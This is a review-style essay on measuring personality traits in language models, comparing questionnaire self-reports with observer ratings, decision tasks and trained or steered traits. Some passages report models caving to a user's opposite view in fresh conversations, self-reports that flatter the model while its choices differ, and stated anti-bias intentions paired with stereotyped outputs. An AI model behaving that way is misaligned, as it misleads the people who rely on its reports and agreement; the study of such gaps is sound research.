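Removing the questionnaire answers from the training data lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy in dialogue from 75.3% to 51.3%, a drop too large to attribute to chance with 100 dialogues. Learning to answer items about itself apparently helped the model express the trait in conversation. The questionnaire answers may have helped simply because they give exact trait levels, while many of the training dialogues are labeled only high or low.

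### Impressions of people and model observers

In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) created 500 chatbots with distinct personality designs and compared the chatbots' questionnaire answers with the impressions of people who interacted with them. The answers correlated only weakly with the personality people perceived and with the quality of the interaction.

This is much lower than the .67 for status updates. That may be partly because the model can describe a whole life in a status update, while an ordinary exchange with a chatbot offers fewer cues. A self-report can match a program's score of one kind of text and still be a poor guide to what users notice.

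Huang and Hadfi (2025), in *Beyond Self-Reports*, replaced most of the human judges with models. They used adjectives like those of Serapio-García and colleagues to give each of 100 GPT-4o agents a trait profile. Each agent then talked with 15 observers, also GPT-4o, playing relatives, friends and people from work. Each pair acted out five everyday scenes, and the observer then filled in a 50-item questionnaire about the agent. The observers had read only the conversations, not the agent's profile.

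Huang and Hadfi also asked 16 people to read five dialogues each and rate an agent on the same questionnaire. The table shows rank correlations.

| Trait | Self-report and prompt | Observers and prompt | Self-report and human raters | Observers and human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 |
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 |
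| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 |

The self-reports almost copy the prompt. The observers' ratings follow it less closely, but for three of the five traits they agree better with the human raters. With only sixteen ratings, these correlations are imprecise (the plausible range for the .48 correlation is about 0 to .79). More convincingly, the observers' scores were closer to the human raters' scores than the self-reports were for every trait in all three models tested.

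The gap was widest for agreeableness. On a five-point scale, observers rated the GPT-4o agents 0.91 points (about one standard deviation) more agreeable than the agents rated themselves. In people, the corresponding gap is at most about a quarter of a standard deviation.

One agent, Ethan, had instructions to be as disagreeable as the scale allowed. He rated himself 1.7 for agreeableness, but the observers rated him 3.0. When his mentor at work asked for advice about a project, Ethan still suggested sharing resources evenly and apologized for not being more help. Huang and Hadfi suspect that alignment training, which pushes a model toward what users prefer, causes the gap. This would fit the parcel-return experiment, in which GPT-4o was very polite by default.

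The observers could instead be lenient, since they run on the same model. But this is less likely to be the full explanation, because the human raters' agreeableness ratings differed from the observers' by .47 points on average, and from the self-reports by 1.19.

Agreement with the prompt stopped improving after five to seven observers. Each additional observer brought five new conversations, so some of the early gain probably came from seeing more behavior, as Epstein's argument about averaging predicts. But averaging only removes errors that differ between observers. If GPT-4o tends to mistake hesitant speech for kindness, all fifteen observers will make that mistake.

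### Stereotypes shared by writer and judge

A larger problem is that the writer and the judge may simply associate the same language with a personality trait. A model told to be extraverted writes about parties and new friends, and a judge that learned from much of the same text rates that writing as highly extraverted. Their agreement shows that the style is recognizable, but it doesn't show whether the model acts like an extravert in other ways.

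Human research suggests that such stereotypes are powerful, because people's word use matches observers' ratings of their personality much more closely than it matches their self-ratings. If models' writing follows these stereotypes, their personality should be easier to infer from text than a person's. The correlations of .67 for models and .38 for people are consistent with this.

Some of the sample posts also read like caricatures. The highly open narrator plays the guitar, visits an art museum and plans a trip to the Great Wall of China. The narrator low in openness rants about liberals and guns, which is unsurprising because prompts for the lowest level of openness include "extremely socially conservative". Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the training data associate certain traits with certain kinds of people.

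Questionnaire results offer indirect support. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles. GPT-4's answers were more consistent than those people's own and sorted more cleanly into separate traits, perhaps because people answer from their own lives, while GPT-4 was working from an idea of what such a person is like.

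The objection applies to some scorers more than others. Apply Magic Sauce was trained on real people's posts, so it should pick up wording that goes with personality in people, whether or not anyone expects it to. The ratings by the model judges in *FATE-5* and the observers in Huang and Hadfi's study aren't tied to real people's writing in this way. *FATE-5*'s training adds to the problem, because its final stage rewards replies from which another language model can recover the target profile. That model was not one of the final judges, but it may well have the same stereotypes. Using human judges doesn't solve this, since people have these stereotypes too.

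Researchers could reduce the problem by counting features that neither writer nor judge is likely to think of. For example, bloggers high in openness use "a" and "the" more often, which few people would expect of an open person. If training a model to be more open also made it use these words more often in its essays, a shared stereotype would be a less likely explanation. The model could still have learned the pattern from open people's writing, particularly if its training data included those bloggers' posts.

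### Style as behavior in its own right

One reply is that style is behavior. Agreeable people swear less and use fewer angry words, so a model that does the same after agreeableness training matches a documented human pattern, even if the effect in people is small. A paper can also limit its claims to style. *LMLPA* (2024), a framework for assessing language models, covers only their "linguistic personality".

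Style is also what users experience. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot knows it only through conversation, so a warm manner may be most of what agreeableness means to them. If a developer wants a more sociable chatbot and people can reliably identify the sociable version, the training has worked.

Written output can also contradict a model's self-report, as a useful criterion must be able to do. Ethan's questionnaire answers made him sound much nastier than he was in conversation, and steering changed the text people read but left the questionnaire scores close to useless.

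This reply holds better for some traits than for others. Much of extraversion and agreeableness consists of how someone treats other people in conversation, so a transcript can contain the behavior itself. Conscientiousness is mostly about what someone does outside conversation. The *FATE-5* topics for it were daily habits and personal goals, which prompt the agents to describe how organized they are. A judge who picks the more conscientious agent from such a dialogue may mostly be comparing two self-descriptions.

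## Decision tasks borrowed from psychology

In a decision task, a person or model makes a choice instead of giving a self-description. Psychologists have many such tasks, from card games that measure risk-taking to staged disagreements that measure conformity, and many of them work as plain text. A researcher can give a model both a questionnaire and a task, check whether the scores correlate, and compare the result with the correlation in people. So far the Big Five have done badly in these comparisons, but it is unclear whether the problem is with the models, the questionnaires or the tasks.

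### Choices in written scenarios

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) presents TRAIT, a test about halfway between a questionnaire and a task. Its 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations cover the Big Five and the three "dark" traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). The researchers had GPT-4 expand 71 items from human questionnaires into 1,600 short descriptions, then set each description in five situations from a large database of commonsense knowledge. For example, the item "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a question from someone who walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. Two of the four answers suit an extravert, such as keeping the walks social, and two suit an introvert, such as walking alone.

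The model has to apply the trait to a specific case, which a questionnaire doesn't require. But its choice has no consequences for it, and every question is derived from a questionnaire item. Two psychology professionals correctly identified the high-trait answers 97.5% of the time in a sample of 200 items. This shows that the answers are recognizable, but not that people high on the trait choose them.

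The format reduces refusals and sensitivity to option order. Models refused 53.9% of BFI items when they could answer freely, but only 3.1% of TRAIT's. Reversing the order of the options changed 62.0% of BFI answers and 33.5% of TRAIT answers. A third is still a lot for a change that doesn't affect the meaning of the question, so Lee and colleagues average over two orders.

Models' choices depended heavily on the situation. For descriptions of agreeableness, models split their choices three to two across the five situations in 51.9% of cases and made the same choice in all five in 11.7%. Random choices would give 62.5% and 6.3%. A single scenario is therefore a poor measure of agreeableness in a model, as it is in a person. Choices were more consistent for conscientiousness, with all five agreeing in 46.4% of cases.

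Persona prompting worked well on these questions. On a scale where 100 means that every choice fits the assigned trait, four prompted models averaged 85.2 and GPT-4 reached 95.2. The prompts also affected traits they didn't mention. GPT-3.5 scored 81.3 on psychopathy when told to be low in agreeableness and 1.7 when told to be high in it. The two traits are also opposed in people, though less strongly, as Lee and colleagues note. The model may have treated "agreeable" as close in meaning to "good", which matters for the Milgram experiment below.

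### Twelve models and five outcomes

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, went further by using tasks whose answers don't name a trait. They tested 12 instruction-tuned models, six with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model took the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals, then did four tasks that gave five outcomes. Each model completed each measure 27 times, with three repetitions for every combination of three system prompts and three temperatures (settings for how randomly the model picks its words).

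The table shows the outcomes, the directions Han and colleagues expected from human research, and the Big Five links that were significant when they analyzed all 12 models together.

| Outcome | What the model does | Expected to rise with | Expected to fall with | Significant links in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking (Columbia Card Task) | States how many of 32 cards to turn over | Openness, extraversion | Conscientiousness, agreeableness | None |
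| Stereotyping (implicit association test) | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness | Lower with openness (as expected) |
| Overconfidence | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 | Extraversion, neuroticism | Openness, conscientiousness, agreeableness | Higher with conscientiousness (opposite) |
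| Inconsistent confidence | Rates its confidence again after seeing its own answer | Neuroticism | The other four traits | Lower with agreeableness (as expected), lower with neuroticism (opposite) |
| Conformity | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user prefers the opposite | Extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism | Openness | Lower with openness (as expected), lower with neuroticism (opposite), lower with conscientiousness (no clear expectation) |

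Where human research gave a clear expectation, three links matched it and three went the opposite way. The results for individual models were similar. About 24% of the links between a trait and an outcome were significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance. Only about 5% of links would be significant if the scores were unrelated, so self-reports and behavior do seem connected, but not in the way they are in humans. The evidence for a connection is weaker than these percentages suggest, because repeated runs of one model are not independent in the way that different people are.

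Links between self-reported traits and behavior matched the human direction slightly more often in larger models. The share that matched was 43% to 50% for small Llama and Qwen models, 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3-235B. Only the last figure was clearly above chance, and with 12 models and this many comparisons, it could easily be luck. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with more conformity among the large models, as in people, but with less among the small ones.

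Han and colleagues then tried persona prompting, with instructions such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They used regressions to predict from a score whether the persona was present. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that it was present by about 50. The same increase in conformity multiplied the odds by 1.03, and by at most about 1.4 across the three prompt wordings. A persona built on words like "disciplined" and "persistent" raised self-reported self-regulation but did not change risk-taking.

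### What the tasks measure

The tasks have weaknesses that make these results less damning than they look. Han and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, but took the expected direction of each effect from a summary of earlier research, which was often about something only loosely related. For conformity, some of the studies they cite are about flattery and impression management in job interviews. According to the summary, self-regulation should increase conformity because ingratiating oneself takes effort, but changing a "yes" to a "no" takes none.

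The persona wording also fits the conformity task poorly. None of its keywords (supportive, compassionate, cooperative, empathetic) means deferential. A compassionate person may well stick to their first answer to a moral dilemma, particularly when only one stranger disagrees, rather than a unanimous group as in Solomon Asch's original experiments.

In the card task, the model gives a single number and never sees a card. The prompt also tells it to maximize its points, so there is a correct answer. Suppose there are $g$ good cards worth $a$ points each and $b$ bad cards that each cost $L$ points and end the game. After $k$ good cards, turning another one pays on average only if

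$$(g-k)\,a > b\,L$$

With 29 good cards worth 10 points and 3 bad cards that cost 50, turning over another card raises the expected score up to and including the fourteenth card. A model that can do the arithmetic will answer 14 whether its persona is bold or timid. A model that can't will give a different number, and its score will reflect its mathematical ability more than its willingness to take risks.

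The implicit association test loses even more when it is adapted to text. In people, it measures how much longer they take to sort words when the categories go against a stereotype, and it is hard to fake because the differences are fractions of a second. The text version has no reaction times. The model is told to write "Black" or "White" after each word and is not allowed to decline or give any other answer, so this version is an explicit test of stereotyping.

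Weak tasks could therefore explain a good part of the failure, more than weak human correlations can. If a trait and an outcome truly correlated at .15, the correlation in a sample of 27 would still have the right sign about 75% of the time, well above the 52% that Han and colleagues found.

### Asking about the task itself

The same group addressed two of these objections in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. The first was that broad traits predict single acts poorly in people too, and the second was that the models had filled in the questionnaires in one conversation and done the tasks in another. So the researchers compared the Big Five with a questionnaire based on the theory of planned behavior, which measures intentions toward one specific act. They gave 11 models each questionnaire and much the same tasks as before, either in the same conversation or in separate ones.

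When the new questionnaire and the tasks were given in the same conversation, questionnaire scores correlated .40 on average with behavior in the card, conformity and confidence tasks, close to the correlation between intentions and behavior in humans. The best Big Five correlations on those tasks were .06 to .07. Each of the 88 Big Five correlations was for one model, task and trait. Three were significant, fewer than expected by chance, and two of those had the wrong sign.

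The comparison somewhat favored the planned-behavior questionnaires. Each one named a policy, such as playing the card game to seek gains or to avoid losses, and the behavior score measured how well the model then followed that policy. The Big Five items mentioned no policy. The researchers defend this difference because they wanted to test specificity. But they also found that models tend to adopt a policy when merely asked to evaluate it, so some of the .40 is probably due to suggestion.

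They checked this by subtracting each model's scores under one policy from its scores under the opposite policy. If stated intentions track behavior, models with bigger changes in intention should also show bigger changes in behavior. This pattern appeared in the card task (.46) but not in the conformity task (−.02).

Separating the conversations was a harder test. The table gives the correlation between the planned-behavior questionnaire and behavior, using the questionnaire's attitude measure for the confidence task and its intention measure for the other tasks. The last column shows how well a model's behavior in one setting predicted its behavior in the other.

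| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Conformity | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Stereotyping | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The confidence result mostly held when the task was moved to a fresh conversation, but the conformity result did not. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never gave in to the user when their own statements about independent judgment were still in the conversation, but they gave in 75% to 100% of the time in a fresh one. A safety check that put the self-report and the task in the same conversation would have missed this.

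The negative figures for stereotyping also remained. Models that expressed a stronger intention to sort words without bias produced more stereotyped pairings. The researchers compare this with people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. A simpler explanation would be that training teaches models to disavow bias without changing their word associations.

Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations. Giving the models characters to play (30 in all) made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the correlation with behavior. For confidence, it lowered the correlation from .53 to .38.

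Measurement error in the Big Five questionnaire is too small to hide a substantial link between models' scores and their behavior. The researchers measured the questionnaire's internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which runs up to 1. When the models played characters, the five scales averaged .79 to .86, about the same as in people. Without characters, the averages were lower, mainly because GPT-4o mini gave almost identical answers every time, but the median model still reached .69 to .85. By the attenuation formula, a reliability of .69 would shrink a true correlation of .30 only to .25, and an observed correlation of .07 corresponds to a true value of about .08.

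Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks on average, as the researchers had expected. This is a difference between models, while the near-zero correlations describe changes within one model from run to run. It hints that the Big Five capture something the within-model correlations don't show. But the comparison covers only 11 models, and openness had an equally strong relation to stereotyping in the opposite direction from the one expected.

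### Tasks matched to single facets

If borrowed tasks fit broad traits badly, one remedy is to build tasks for narrow facets and test them on people first. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) did this for *ActTraitBench*, adapting classic experiments on topics such as conformity, deadlines and the wish for company into short scenarios, each aimed at one facet of the BFI-2. The respondent gives a number from 0 to 99, then explains it in about 50 words. In the aesthetic sensitivity scenario, the respondent is buying a sturdy but plain cup for 99 points and says how many extra points they would pay for an artistic version that works no better.

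GPT-5.4 reads the number and the explanation and gives a score from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of 200 responses, and 98.5% were within one point. They then correlated people's scores with their BFI-2 answers, rewrote the scenarios that showed no significant correlation, and tested again. After three rounds, 11 of the 15 facets had a working scenario.

| Trait | Facet | Correlation with self-report in people | Participants |
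|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability | .53 | 94 |
| Extraversion | Assertiveness | .36 | 94 |
| Agreeableness | Compassion | .28 | 94 |
| Agreeableness | Trust | .21 | 94 |
| Conscientiousness | Productiveness | .54 | 94 |
| Conscientiousness | Organization | .41 | 47 |
| Neuroticism | Depression | .33 | 94 |
| Neuroticism | Anxiety | .32 | 94 |
| Neuroticism | Emotional volatility | .30 | 47 |
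| Openness | Intellectual curiosity | .36 | 94 |
| Openness | Aesthetic sensitivity | .41 | 94 |

This is the only one of these studies that checked its tasks on people, which makes it the best human benchmark. Its correlations are probably too high, though, because rewriting scenarios until they reach significance favors lucky results. Trust and volatility only just reached significance, which requires a correlation of about .20 with 94 people and .29 with 47. The scoring also depends partly on self-report. The judge model receives the facet's definition and sample questionnaire items, so a person who writes that beautiful objects matter to them scores higher partly for saying so. The tasks also don't involve exchanging real points.

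The facets without a scenario are energy level, respectfulness, creative imagination and responsibility. It is unfortunate that responsibility has none, because responsibility is presumably what most developers want from a conscientious model.

To compare self-reports with decisions, Yang and colleagues first put them on a common scale. If a decision score is higher than, say, 70% of the judge's scores for that facet, they replace it with the BFI-2 score that is higher than 70% of people's. They then calculate the "knowledge–decision gap":

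$$G_{KD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\left(K_i^{(m)} - D_i^{(m)}\right)^2$$

Here $K_i^{(m)}$ is the self-reported score for trait $i$ in run $m$, $D_i^{(m)}$ is the score from decisions, and $M$ is the number of runs, which was three. The gap is the average squared difference over the five traits. People had a gap of 0.445, or a typical difference of about two thirds of a point. A moderate correlation produces roughly this gap. For example, if both scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and correlate at .5, the expected gap is 2 × 0.49 × (1 − .5) = 0.49.

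The table gives the gap for 14 models and for people, along with the difference between self-report and decisions for two traits. The difference is positive when the self-report was higher. The next two columns show how far self-reports and decisions were from the target when the model received a persona high (4) or low (2) on a trait. The last column shows how much the researchers' prompting remedy changed the gap.

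| Respondent | Gap | Conscientiousness difference | Neuroticism difference | Persona miss, self-report | Persona miss, decisions | Gap with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.445 | +0.18 | −0.08 | | | |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.189 | +0.18 | +0.51 | 0.94 | 0.92 | −2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.234 | +0.25 | −0.30 | 0.49 | 0.68 | +25% |
| GPT-4o | 0.283 | +0.67 | −0.78 | 0.48 | 0.49 | −28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.471 | +0.21 | −0.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 | −30% |
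| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.505 | +1.31 | −0.71 | 0.31 | 0.54 | −37% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.574 | +0.81 | −1.29 | 0.12 | 0.55 | −17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.591 | +0.32 | −0.71 | 0.59 | 0.64 | −9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.654 | +0.76 | −1.19 | 0.21 | 0.52 | −8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.749 | +0.30 | −0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | −22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.849 | +0.52 | −1.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 | −19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.541 | +1.60 | −1.79 | 0.26 | 0.32 | −16% |
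| GLM-5 | 1.789 | +1.21 | −2.31 | 0.16 | 0.41 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.834 | +1.21 | −1.67 | 0.19 | 0.56 | −17% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.170 | +1.53 | −1.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 | −41% |

Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap than people did. But a small gap isn't necessarily good. Qwen3-1.7B has the smallest because it stays near the middle of the scale in both its self-reports and its decisions. A model that answered 3 on every item would have a gap of zero without showing any discernible personality.

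All 14 models scored higher on conscientiousness in their self-reports than in their decisions, and 13 scored lower on neuroticism. GLM-5's neuroticism score was 1.08 in its self-report, almost the lowest possible, but 3.39 in its decisions. Most of the models' decision scores for these two traits were within about half a point of the human average, so the large gaps come mainly from flattering self-reports. The conscientiousness comparison is slightly uneven because the self-report covers responsibility and the decisions don't.

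With personas, the decisions of 12 models were further from the target than their self-reports, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that personas affect words more than choices. The personas still changed the decisions, which missed the target by about 0.59 on average, compared with 0.44 for self-reports. A model that ignored its persona and stayed at 3 would miss by 1.0. An agreeable persona had a much smaller effect in the conformity task. Matching the task to the facet probably explains some of the difference, but the written explanations may too, because a model can simply write what its persona would say.

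Yang and colleagues' remedy, the Chain of Cognitive Alignment, has the model answer three questions before it decides: what its personality is, which of its traits the situation involves, and how to act consistently with them. This lowered the gap in 12 of 13 models, from an average of 1.130 to 0.892. Results for individual models are uncertain because each rests on a single run. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, had a starting gap of 1.856 in that run, compared with 0.749 in the main experiment.

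In tests on seven models, a reminder of their persona alone achieved about four fifths of the remedy's improvement, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the gap slightly larger. Leaving the questionnaire answers in the conversation, with no request for consistency, cut the average gap from 0.890 to 0.419, which is smaller than the gap in people. A developer who wants a consistent character could use any of the methods that narrow the gap, but a tester should avoid them because a model that has just read its own self-description can match it by copying.

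### Agreeable personas in a simulated Milgram experiment

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told participants to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but many participants continued even after the learner pounded on the wall and fell silent. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) turns this into a story in which a language model writes what the participant does at each voltage. What the model writes determines how the story continues.

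In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024) gave the participant, known as the Teacher, a personality. They ran the story 50 times per personality with each of three models. The table shows the average level at which the Teacher withdrew, so a higher number means the Teacher obeyed for longer.

| Model | No personality | Least agreeable | Most agreeable | Least conscientious | Most conscientious |
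|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 33.9 | 5.5 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.4 | 35.4 | 24.7 | 33.3 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6 | 27.1 | 15.4 | 19.1 | 25.3 |

Agreeable Teachers stopped earlier in all three models. In GPT-4o, they all stopped before the learner began pounding on the wall. Conscientiousness made no significant difference. The effect of agreeableness also held in GPT-4o with a reworded introduction.

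People showed the opposite pattern in a version of the experiment staged as a television quiz. More agreeable and conscientious contestants were more obedient, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society. Zakazov and colleagues conclude that the models fail to act in line with their assigned personalities.

That conclusion is too strong for agreeableness. The human result comes from 66 people who answered the personality questions after the quiz, and the researchers acknowledged a slim possibility that the quiz had influenced their answers. In a sample of that size, an observed correlation of .30 would be compatible with a true value from about .06 to .51. The direction is plausible, but the result is too uncertain to justify failing a model that doesn't match it.

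The situation also puts two parts of agreeableness in conflict, because compassion is a reason to spare the learner and compliance is a reason to obey the experimenter. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* notes that psychologists originally treated compliance as part of agreeableness. Compliance apparently outweighed compassion in the quiz, but the reverse was true of the models' agreeable Teachers, who worried about the learner, apologized and showed remorse. Zakazov and colleagues observe that the trait seemed to work as a measure of how "good" or "evil" the Teacher was, which fits GPT-3.5's choices on TRAIT. The models' version of agreeableness does seem simplified, but an agreeable character could plausibly refuse to hurt a stranger.

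The same study used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player offers a share of $10 and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. More agreeable personas accepted more unfair offers, as more agreeable people do. More open personas accepted fewer, the opposite of the pattern in people. Another facet of openness doesn't easily explain this mismatch, although the human finding comes from a single doctoral dissertation. Raising a trait one step at a time changed behavior steadily only in GPT-4.

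A better test of agreeableness would vary who decides on the shocks. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants had no experimenter to obey and chose how many shocks to order. The less kind participants, as measured by a psychopathy scale, ordered more (a correlation of .37). Researchers could give the simulated Teacher the same freedom. If agreeable and disagreeable personas differ just as much when nobody gives orders, the gap in the original story has little to do with obedience.

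## Experiments that change the trait by training or steering

The Milgram Teachers and the personas in the card game got their traits only from their instructions. A more direct experiment changes the trait inside the model, by training its weights or steering its activations, and then measures behavior. If the behavior differs from the original model's, the intervention caused the difference, but not necessarily through the trait. The same intervention can also change how long the model's answers are, how often it refuses and how well it reasons.

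### Training on dialogues and essays

Li and colleagues wanted the 100,000 dialogues of BIG5-CHAT to reflect how people with a given trait really write, so two models produced each reply together. At every step, a language model gives each possible next word a score, called a logit. The researchers added the logits of an expert model, trained on Facebook posts, to those of an ordinary one:

$$z_{\text{combined}} = z_{\text{base}} + \gamma\,z_{\text{expert}}$$

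At $\gamma = 0$ the text comes from the ordinary model alone, and a larger $\gamma$ gives the expert more influence. To check the experts, the researchers trained a classifier to tell high from low trait levels in the original Facebook posts. Its label matched the intended level for 80.4% of the experts' posts, compared with 59.2% of posts that GPT-4o-mini wrote when asked for a given level.

The classifier was right about 93.8% of real posts, which is suspiciously high. If a correlation of .30 corresponds to 65% accuracy, 93.8% accuracy requires a correlation of about .88. Yet the strongest correlations between people's word use and their self-reported traits are around .1 to .2, even in texts far longer than a Facebook post. The most likely explanation is that another program had estimated the trait scores from the wording of the posts. If so, the dialogues reflect the kind of writing that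 a program scores as extraverted, and the training data are less closely tied to people's personalities than they appear.

Li and colleagues' larger model reached the top of the conscientiousness scale after every kind of training and also after a simple instruction. In their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, preference training (DPO) appeared to change neuroticism greatly on the BFI but hardly at all on the IPIP-NEO. The high and low versions scored 3.5 and 1.1 on the BFI, and 3.8 and 3.7 on the IPIP-NEO.

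Training on longer texts made models' questionnaire answers steadier but rarely produced the intended personality profile. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* fine-tuned models on 2,467 essays of about 770 words each, labeled with the writers' Big Five profiles. The models' answers then varied roughly 15% to 33% less when the wording of the prompt changed. With each trait either high or low, there are 32 possible profiles, and no model matched more than three of them on all five traits. One model matched three without any fine-tuning.

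That standard is strict, because a model that got each trait right 62% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 9% of the time, or in about three cases out of 32. So the result doesn't rule out modest success on single traits. The researchers didn't measure behavior, so the study doesn't show whether a model with steadier answers also acts more steadily.

### Reasoning accuracy as a test of conscientiousness

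Besides questionnaires, Li and colleagues gave their models eight standard benchmarks of social, mathematical, commonsense and general reasoning and of truthfulness. They summarize human research as showing that openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness help reasoning, while extraversion and neuroticism hinder it. The table shows the larger model's average accuracy in percent. Without any personality instruction or training, the model scored 54.5%.

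| Trait | Prompted, high | Prompted, low | Supervised, high | Supervised, low | DPO, high | DPO, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 54.0 | 53.7 | 60.5 | 58.9 | 54.3 | 56.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 47.9 | 41.9 | 60.9 | 56.9 | 53.1 | 42.2 |
| Extraversion | 50.9 | 49.7 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 47.5 | 60.2 |
| Agreeableness | 53.6 | 50.5 | 60.4 | 57.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Neuroticism | 42.0 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 36.9 | 57.5 |

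The differences have the expected direction for all five traits after supervised fine-tuning, for four with prompting, and for three after DPO. If the directions were random, at least four would match about 19% of the time, so only the supervised result is much better than chance. Conscientiousness and neuroticism are the only traits that matched under all three methods. Li and colleagues claim only that the pattern "somewhat" aligns with human findings.

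The training method made at least as much difference as the trait. After supervised fine-tuning, even the model trained to be unconscientious (56.9) scored higher than the original (54.5), while the DPO model trained to be conscientious (53.1) scored lower. Most of the gain from supervised fine-tuning came from the commonsense questions, where the original model scored 53.7 and every fine-tuned version scored at least 73.2. Training on small talk may have taught the 70-billion-parameter model to answer in a form that the scoring program could read, and probably didn't teach it common sense.

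Even a clear difference in benchmark scores between the high and low versions would be weak evidence of conscientiousness. In people, conscientiousness is nearly uncorrelated with intelligence test scores, and it predicts school grades largely because conscientious students do the work. A benchmark question gives a model little chance to skip work, so it measures the model's best performance more than its typical behavior.

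After supervised fine-tuning, the high-conscientiousness model's advantage over the low version was largest on commonsense questions, at 6.2 points, and smallest in mathematics, at 2.2. If the model scored higher because it was more careful, its advantage should have been largest in mathematics, where a single slip ruins a long calculation.

Role-play is a simpler explanation for the low scores. The test prompts specified which trait level the trained models should show, and a model playing a careless person may give careless answers to questions it could get right. The most extreme case is high neuroticism after DPO, which scored 22.1% in mathematics, compared with 62.5% for low neuroticism. A model that wrote about feeling overwhelmed and never finished the calculation would score this low. That behavior would be closer to a person having a panic attack during an exam than to the modest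 differences psychologists find between people.

The same problems could still serve as a behavioral test. A researcher could pick ones that both versions solve equally well, give each version time and a calculator, and count how often it checks an answer without being asked.

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, also relate personality scores to accuracy, but did not train models toward a trait. They made eleven variants of Llama-3-8B by training it further, each on a different mixture of text, such as legal documents or classic literature, with about 69 million tokens per mixture. They then gave the original and the variants a 1,000-item Big Five questionnaire and exam questions. On the harder exam, extraversion correlated .43 with accuracy in science and mathematics. Wang and colleagues suggest that extraverted models write more and so reason more fully.

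The correlation of .43 between extraversion and accuracy is not significant, since with 12 models it would need to reach about .58. It also depends entirely on the original model, which had the highest extraversion score and was the most accurate because further training mostly made the variants worse. Without the original, the correlation is −.06. Trait scores also barely differed between the models. Conscientiousness scores, for example, ranged from 2.93 to 3.46 on a five-point scale, which left little variation in personality to correlate with accuracy.

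### Ten adapters and a control

*Persona Cartography* is a better guide to behavior because its tests include situations in which a trait could do harm or good. Baines and colleagues trained two adapters per trait, an amplifier and a suppressor. Each began with a short description of an assistant that is high (or low) on the trait, is unlike the opposite pole, and doesn't vary on the other four traits. A teacher model then wrote both responses in every training pair, the preferred one in character and the rejected one from the opposite pole. In *Open Character Training*, the untrained model had written the rejected response. Using the teacher for both made the responses differ mainly in the trait and brought the amplifiers and suppressors closer to being opposites.

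After DPO on these pairs, the researchers fine-tuned each model on its own reflections and conversations with itself. They ran the full evaluation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained adapters for several Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Language models rated the trained models' free text on a scale from −4 to 4, after the researchers had calibrated them against a panel validated by people. All ten adapters moved their target trait in the intended direction, and moved it more than any other trait. Changing one trait usually caused smaller changes in others. The original model's score limits how far an adapter can move a trait, which affects comparisons between adapters. The original model scored about 2 on openness, so an amplifier could add at most about 2 points, while a suppressor could take away about 6.

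In people, a trait is a tendency that persists, so a change that fades after a few messages is not a trait in any useful sense. One experiment tested whether lowered openness lasts through 15-turn conversations, using either a system prompt or the adapter to lower it. Openness gradually drifted back to its original level with the prompt but stayed low with the adapter. The experiment had only 20 conversations per condition, but it gives a reason to test trained traits separately from prompted ones, which look much the same on a questionnaire.

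### Frustration on impossible tasks

Soligo and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B's replies grow increasingly desperate when it can't solve a problem, to the point of pleading in capital letters for someone to stop the puzzle. Baines and colleagues repeated the setup with neuroticism adapters. Each conversation spent eight turns on an unsolvable task, and a judge rated the frustration expressed in every reply. Amplifying neuroticism raised the ratings, and suppressing it lowered them.

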